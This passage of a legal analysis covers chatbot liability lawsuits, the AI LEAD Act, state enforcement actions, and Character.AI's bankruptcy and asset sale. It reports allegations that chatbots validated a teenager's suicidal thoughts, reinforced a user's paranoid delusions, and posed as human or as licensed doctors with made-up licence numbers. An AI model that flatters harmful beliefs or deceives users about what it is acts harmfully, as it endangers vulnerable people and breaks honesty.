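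Garcia's complaint never used the term "alter ego", but Judge Conway found allegations that might support that theory. Garcia said the founders had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules and had left behind "a shell of a company" when they returned to Google. The judge denied the founders' motions for the time being and gave Garcia 90 days to look for evidence. She allowed the founders to try again afterwards, and Shazeer did so in August 2025.

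The second requirement looks like the hardest for Garcia to meet. Engineers often leave large companies to build what their employers won't release, and that alone is not an improper use of a corporation. The Tech Justice Law Project announced that the claims against the founders would go forward, but did not mention that the court had not yet decided whether it had jurisdiction over them.

### Duty, causation and the claim that failed

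Judge Conway dismissed one claim outright, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact for this claim, and the defendant must have aimed the conduct at the plaintiff or carried it out in her presence. The conduct here happened through a screen, and Garcia did not know about it at the time. (The National Law Review mistakenly lists this claim as surviving.) The judge also dismissed the claims against Alphabet, which Garcia had agreed to drop at the April 2025 hearing.

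The judge let the negligence claims proceed, but rejected one of Garcia's arguments for them. A defendant in Florida usually has no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless it has custody of them, as a hospital does. Garcia argued that Character Technologies' control over its app was similar. The judge found no authority for that, and instead accepted the more general rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions.

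To win on negligence, Garcia would have had to prove causation as well as duty. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's conduct and a death, though with exceptions. She would also have had to connect the death to a particular defect. If she relied on the missing age check, for example, she would have needed to show that the company should also have set a higher minimum age, because a check that enforced the app's 12-and-up rating would have let a 14-year-old in.

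Garcia also said in her complaint that a therapist had diagnosed her son with anxiety and a mood disorder after he began using the app. She considered these conditions part of the harm, but the defendants could have told a jury that the conditions were a separate cause of his death.

Garcia's claim that the company failed to warn parents was simpler. She said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. The defendants objected that she had not shown that she habitually read warnings or monitored his use of technology, but the judge knew of no rule that required her to plead this.

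### The cases against OpenAI

The same issues are now before California's courts in suits over ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts. The law firm Anderson Kill says they plead both strict liability and negligence. Their main theory is that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal. This test helps a plaintiff who can't easily prove how engineers should have built a language model. OpenAI can respond that the public has no settled expectations of such a new product.

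In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and blamed misuse. Its terms barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent, and it said that ChatGPT had urged the boy to seek help more than 100 times. The misuse argument may not carry much weight, because product law generally expects makers to plan for foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that teenagers will ignore terms of service. The messages urging him to seek help could help either side, because they are evidence both that the safeguards worked and that the system kept the conversation going after repeatedly detecting the danger.

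*First County Bank v. OpenAI* concerns a woman whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions about her. The bank is suing as executor of her estate. She was a bystander, but California courts have allowed bystanders to sue under strict liability since 1969. Causation is probably harder to prove than in *Raine*, because OpenAI can point to a deliberate crime by another adult.

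The son's estate filed its own suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, in federal court. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that both suits plead strict liability, negligence, wrongful death, survival claims and violations of California's unfair competition law. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because the two cases overlapped.

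He refused on April 13, 2026. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that whether the chatbot caused the mother's death by encouraging harm to others is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's suicide. A finding on causation in one case might therefore not decide the other, even though both deaths followed from the same conversations.

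In the state courts, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered on February 3, 2026 that *Raine*, *First County Bank* and a number of similar suits proceed together. The order is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), California Superior Court, but coordinating the cases does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. Judge Seeborg's ruling did not address that question either.

California trial courts are divided on whether an app is a product. Against the social media ruling, the plaintiffs can cite Rulings.law's *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a tentative ruling that alleging Uber's app was a product was enough at that early stage. The *Argast* judge also noted that a trial court's written ruling has no value as precedent, so an appeal will probably have to settle the question for the state.

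### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could decide by statute whether a chatbot app is a product and who is liable for it. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill to do so on September 29, 2025. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car. Parents can already sue the maker of such a car.

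The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would make every AI system a "covered product" and let people sue its developer in federal court on any of four grounds:

- The developer was careless in designing the system.
- It was careless about warnings or instructions.
- It broke an express promise about the system.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even in foreseeable misuse. This ground is strict liability, so it applies even if the developer took all possible care.

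For a defective design, the claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

The bill would move Judge Conway's line considerably closer to the plaintiffs' position. Its definition of "design" covers the choice of training data, fine-tuning, and "unexpected skills or behaviors". A bot's repeated claims to be human would very likely qualify, even if nobody at the company had intended them. The sponsors say in the bill's findings that it works "without implicating expressive speech", but that statement can't override the First Amendment, and defendants would still argue that particular legal claims targeted speech.

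The bill would also help families in Garcia's position by counting emotional distress as a harm and presuming that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18. It would bar terms of service that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability. It would apply to suits filed after it became law even if the harm came earlier, which the National Law Review expects to raise objections about fairness and due process.

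The bill offers less help against a company in Google's position. It covers developers, who design, code, produce, own or substantially modify a system, and deployers, who use or operate one. A company that only supplied computing power might be neither. If a developer is insolvent, the claimant can pursue a deployer instead, but Google has said it never used Character.AI's models in its products.

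The bill has made little progress. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King signed on as cosponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, and in June PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill-tracking page, still showed it in the Senate Judiciary Committee. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills up to August 3, lists only the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 as enacted. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

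A newer House proposal addresses part of the same problem. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

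## How commentators judged the settlements, and what followed

JURIST, a legal news service, called the January agreement "a landmark settlement for AI-related harm cases". People who hope lawsuits can hold AI companies accountable for harm had some reason to agree, because Google and Character.AI had settled with five sets of plaintiffs before any court had found that a chatbot caused a death.

Calvert, writing in February 2026, was less impressed. He called the safety promises in the parties' joint statement "good news", but said the settlements would not resolve the critical questions: whether a chatbot is a product or a service, what causes a person to take their own life, and whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. He also expected many more suits. Law firms were advertising for clients, the Federal Trade Commission had been investigating companion chatbots since September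 2025, and the Social Media Victims Law Center had filed seven suits against OpenAI in November. Calvert believes the First Amendment does protect chatbot output, which gave him reason to want a ruling, but his prediction of more suits doesn't depend on that view.

Because the terms are secret, it is hard to check the hopeful reading that the settlements will deter other companies. Deterrence requires those companies to have some idea what the settlements cost. Defence lawyers and insurers may hear more than the public does, but nobody outside the deal can say whether the cost was high. Later plaintiffs also lost the chance to cite a verdict or build on trial evidence, though it would be unfair to blame the families, who had no duty to spend more years in court for the benefit of strangers.

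A private contract also binds only the parties that sign it. That is a good argument for legislation, because a statute can set the same rules for every chatbot company, including ones nobody has sued yet.

### The under-18 ban came before the settlements

Character.AI's clearest change was its ban on open-ended chats for users under 18. The company announced the ban on October 29, 2025, about ten weeks before the first settlement filing, according to coverage linked in CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Minors could still use the app to make one-off stories and videos.

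The lawsuits may have led to the ban, but the settlements came after it. By October 2025 Garcia's suit was a year old and had survived the motion to dismiss, and three more families had sued the month before. Federal regulators and Senate Democrats were also asking about the company's safety practices, so it is hard to say how much the families' lawsuits contributed. The company described the changes as "more conservative than our peers", as quoted in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

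A year later, a group of state attorneys general listed the ban's weaknesses in a court notice, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes in detail. They wrote that the ban covers only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, that users can get around it, and that it doesn't cover a feature called Stories. Their main concern was that the ban was "voluntary and could be rolled back at any time", including by a new owner.

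That last complaint suggests that if the confidential settlements required Character.AI to keep the ban, the states either didn't know or didn't expect the promise to bind a buyer.

### What the states' cases added

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI and its founders on January 8, 2026, the day after the parties told Judge Conway about their settlement. Coleman alleges that the app encourages suicide, self-injury and isolation, and exposes minors to sexual content, violence and drug use. He also quotes the company's marketing claim that its Characters were "good at pretending to be real".

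According to company figures made public through the suit, people had created more than 21.6 million Character.AI accounts in the United States by March 13, 2025. Users had given an age under 18 on more than 2.1 million of them. The true number of minors was probably higher, because the company relied on the ages users typed in.

In October 2026 Kentucky released its complaint against Character.AI without redactions. The full version describes harmful conversations and weak age safeguards, according to BriefTea's *Kentucky Unredacts Character.AI Lawsuit*, a short summary of a report in The Verge. No court has tested these allegations. The public still learned more about the company from the complaint than from the settlements, which left even Garcia without access to some of her son's messages.

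On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board brought a narrower action, alleging that a character had presented itself as a licensed medical doctor. RoboRhythms, a blog, reports that the bots allegedly claimed to be psychiatrists and gave made-up licence numbers. The board can object to the false claim itself, so it probably doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt. It would then avoid the arguments about causation that would have made Garcia's case hard to win at trial.

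Kentucky was still pursuing its case in October, and Bot Mutiny reports no ruling in either case. Both cases fit Calvert's prediction, although he was writing mainly about suits by injured people and their families. State officials have since sued OpenAI too, with Florida filing in June 2026 and at least six more states on October 14, according to Moen (2026) in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a review of court records published by an app maker. Moen also found that, as of October 25, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

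Garcia deserves some credit for the states' interest. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that several states began investigating Character.AI because of a 2024 wrongful death suit whose allegations match hers. This supports the hopeful view better than the settlement does, because the complaint prompted investigations long before anyone agreed to pay.

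### What Meta agreed to do

In August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to a very different kind of settlement. It will pay more than $17 billion to resolve claims by 47 states and several territories that it designed Instagram to be addictive and misled the public about the risks to children. Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026) lists the changes Meta must make, including these:

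- Children get a combined limit of two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook, with forced pauses along the way.
- They cannot use either platform between midnight and 6 a.m.
- Meta must stop sending them push notifications during school hours.
- It must verify ages more effectively and strengthen its safeguards against content about suicide and self-harm.
- An independent auditor and the states will check whether the changes work.

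Colorado published the agreement, so anyone can read it and complain if Meta breaks it. A federal judge in California approved a $17.1 billion deal with 29 states after questioning the lawyers about its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

The difference from the Character.AI settlements comes mostly from who sued. Attorneys general act for the public, so they can demand changes that protect every child in a state and have good reason to publish what they win. A family's lawyer has to put the client first, and the client may want money, privacy and an end to the case. The states also had far more leverage because they had been investigating since 2021, a trial was already under way, and Meta could afford to pay.

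Meta's settlement weakens the argument that only legislation can change an industry. The daily limit will fall to one hour on each platform for ten years if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said the changes went "well beyond what any court has ordered or is likely to order". He helped negotiate them, so he is not a neutral judge, but a jury's damages award would not normally include nighttime limits on Instagram use. Like the families' settlements, the deal ended the states' case without a final ruling on whether the company had broken the law.

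The states tried to get something similar from Character.AI. They said in their October notice that they had worked with the company on terms to address its safety and privacy problems but "could not reach agreement" before it went bankrupt.

### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on October 12, 2026. The company said it hoped to sell the business by the end of the year and would shut the platform down if it could not. It reported between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to CNN, and more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

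Character.AI gave legal trouble as only one of the reasons for its bankruptcy. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In court, the company listed its high costs first and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" second.

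The accounts support that order. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives the main figures from a declaration by Adams, as reported by the news site 404 Media:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing costs, 2024 | $13.8 million a month |
| Computing costs, 2025 | $10 million a month |
| Computing costs, January to August 2026 | $56.1 million in total |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | $19.7 million in total |
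| Highest revenue in any month, from all sources | $5.3 million |
| Loss as of August 2026 | $8–9 million a month |

The 2026 computing bill works out at about $7 million a month. The company didn't earn enough to cover that even in its best month ever, let alone pay its staff. It had already cut costs by moving to cheaper chips and adapting models that other developers had released, and had added advertising and in-app purchases.

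The lawsuits still made things worse. The company said legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, though the reported figures don't show how much it spent on them. Litigation may also have done damage that doesn't appear in the accounts. Jason Koebler of 404 Media pointed out that many AI companies have similar costs, but OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to keep raising money. An investor considering a rescue of Character.AI would have had to weigh Kentucky's suit, the other states' investigations and the chance of more claims from families. 404 Media's earlier article *Lobotomized Character AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* blamed the app's decline on both weak economics and growing regulation, which seems about right.

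The bankruptcy also shows a limit to using liability to make companies careful. A startup that loses $8 million a month may not survive long enough to pay a large judgment, so the threat of one affects it less than it would a rich company. This makes Google's part in the settlements more important, because Google could have paid almost any award. The limits of liability are also a reason to want rules that apply before anyone gets hurt.

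### The sale and the users' chats

Disney made the first offer, a "stalking horse" bid that set a minimum for other bidders to beat. It agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. In 2025 Disney had demanded that Character.AI stop using Disney characters, and in September 2026 it had hired Character.AI's previous chief executive, Karandeep Anand.

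The platform itself attracted a less familiar buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. It was the only bidder disclosed before the auction, and its backers had set it up a day before Character.AI picked it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. Octave Fund I, a New York venture fund, owns Smirks and Pangs, according to Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*.

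In their October 14 notice, forty attorneys general had asked for conditions on any sale. They wanted the buyer to check ages properly, restrict minors' open-ended chats, remove characters that posed as doctors or therapists, and let users delete their data first. In November, a group of 42 asked the court to reject the auction, which would have included users' private chats (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Sale*, 2026). They said the company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information.

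The auction went ahead on December 1. Smirks and Pangs won the platform, including the brand, apps and AI models, with a bid that the company valued at more than $32 million. According to Faisal, $24.7 million of that is cash. Disney won its licence for $20 million. Both bids are far below the company's billion-dollar valuation in 2023.

The company answered some of the states' objections when it named the winning bidders in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It said the buyer would keep running the app and would not receive under-18 users' accounts or data. But the states had already warned that Character.AI had probably recorded many minors as adults. Unless the company finds those accounts before the transfer, the buyer will receive their chats along with those of adult users.

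The bankruptcy court will consider the sale on December 7 and 8, 2026, and the company expects to complete it around December 31. Several states' chatbot safety laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026), an automated news summary. If those laws cover the app, they will bind the new owner regardless of what the old one promised, an advantage that supporters of legislation would expect.

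### What bankruptcy does to other claims

A Chapter 11 filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the bankrupt company. A family with an unsettled injury claim against Character.AI would usually have to file it in the bankruptcy and share the available money with the other creditors. The company told the court that its creditor list had more than 200 parties. The pause doesn't normally protect other defendants, so a family could still sue Google or the founders.

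The bankruptcy pause doesn't stop states from enforcing their safety and consumer-protection laws, so Kentucky and Pennsylvania can probably continue their cases against the company. A court could order the company to change its conduct and decide how much it owes in penalties, but the states would have to collect the money through the bankruptcy, like other creditors.

The states pressed for conditions before the sale because an order against the old company may be of little use once someone else runs the app. Character.AI is also asking the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. If the court agrees, people with old claims will generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, not from the buyer. The buyer will still be responsible for what it does with the app afterwards.

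### Whether the families had been paid

The families seem to have finished the paperwork for the January settlements just as the company failed. News coverage largely stopped in July, but Moen followed the court records into October. A California probate court approved a "global settlement" in July 2026, and a referee approved each individual settlement on October 11, the day before the bankruptcy filing. Garcia dismissed her case with prejudice on October 15, so she cannot bring it again, and the parties in Texas ended theirs the same way on October 21. Moen counts four family suits dismissed this way in October, one fewer than the five in the January agreement.

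The New York plaintiff told the court that the deal covered "numerous claimants". That may mean Character.AI and Google also settled with families who had never sued, in which case the public doesn't even know how many people the agreement covers.

No public record shows whether Character.AI still owed any of the families money when it filed for bankruptcy. The dismissals suggest that it didn't, or that the money was already safe, because a careful lawyer would not permanently give up claims against a newly bankrupt company without being confident of payment. Google or an insurer may have paid, or the parties may have set the money aside earlier.

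If Character.AI did pay from its own funds, the families could have to return some of the money. Bankruptcy law lets a failed company recover some payments it made to creditors in the 90 days before filing, and the individual approvals fell within that period. Money from Google would be much less exposed to that risk.
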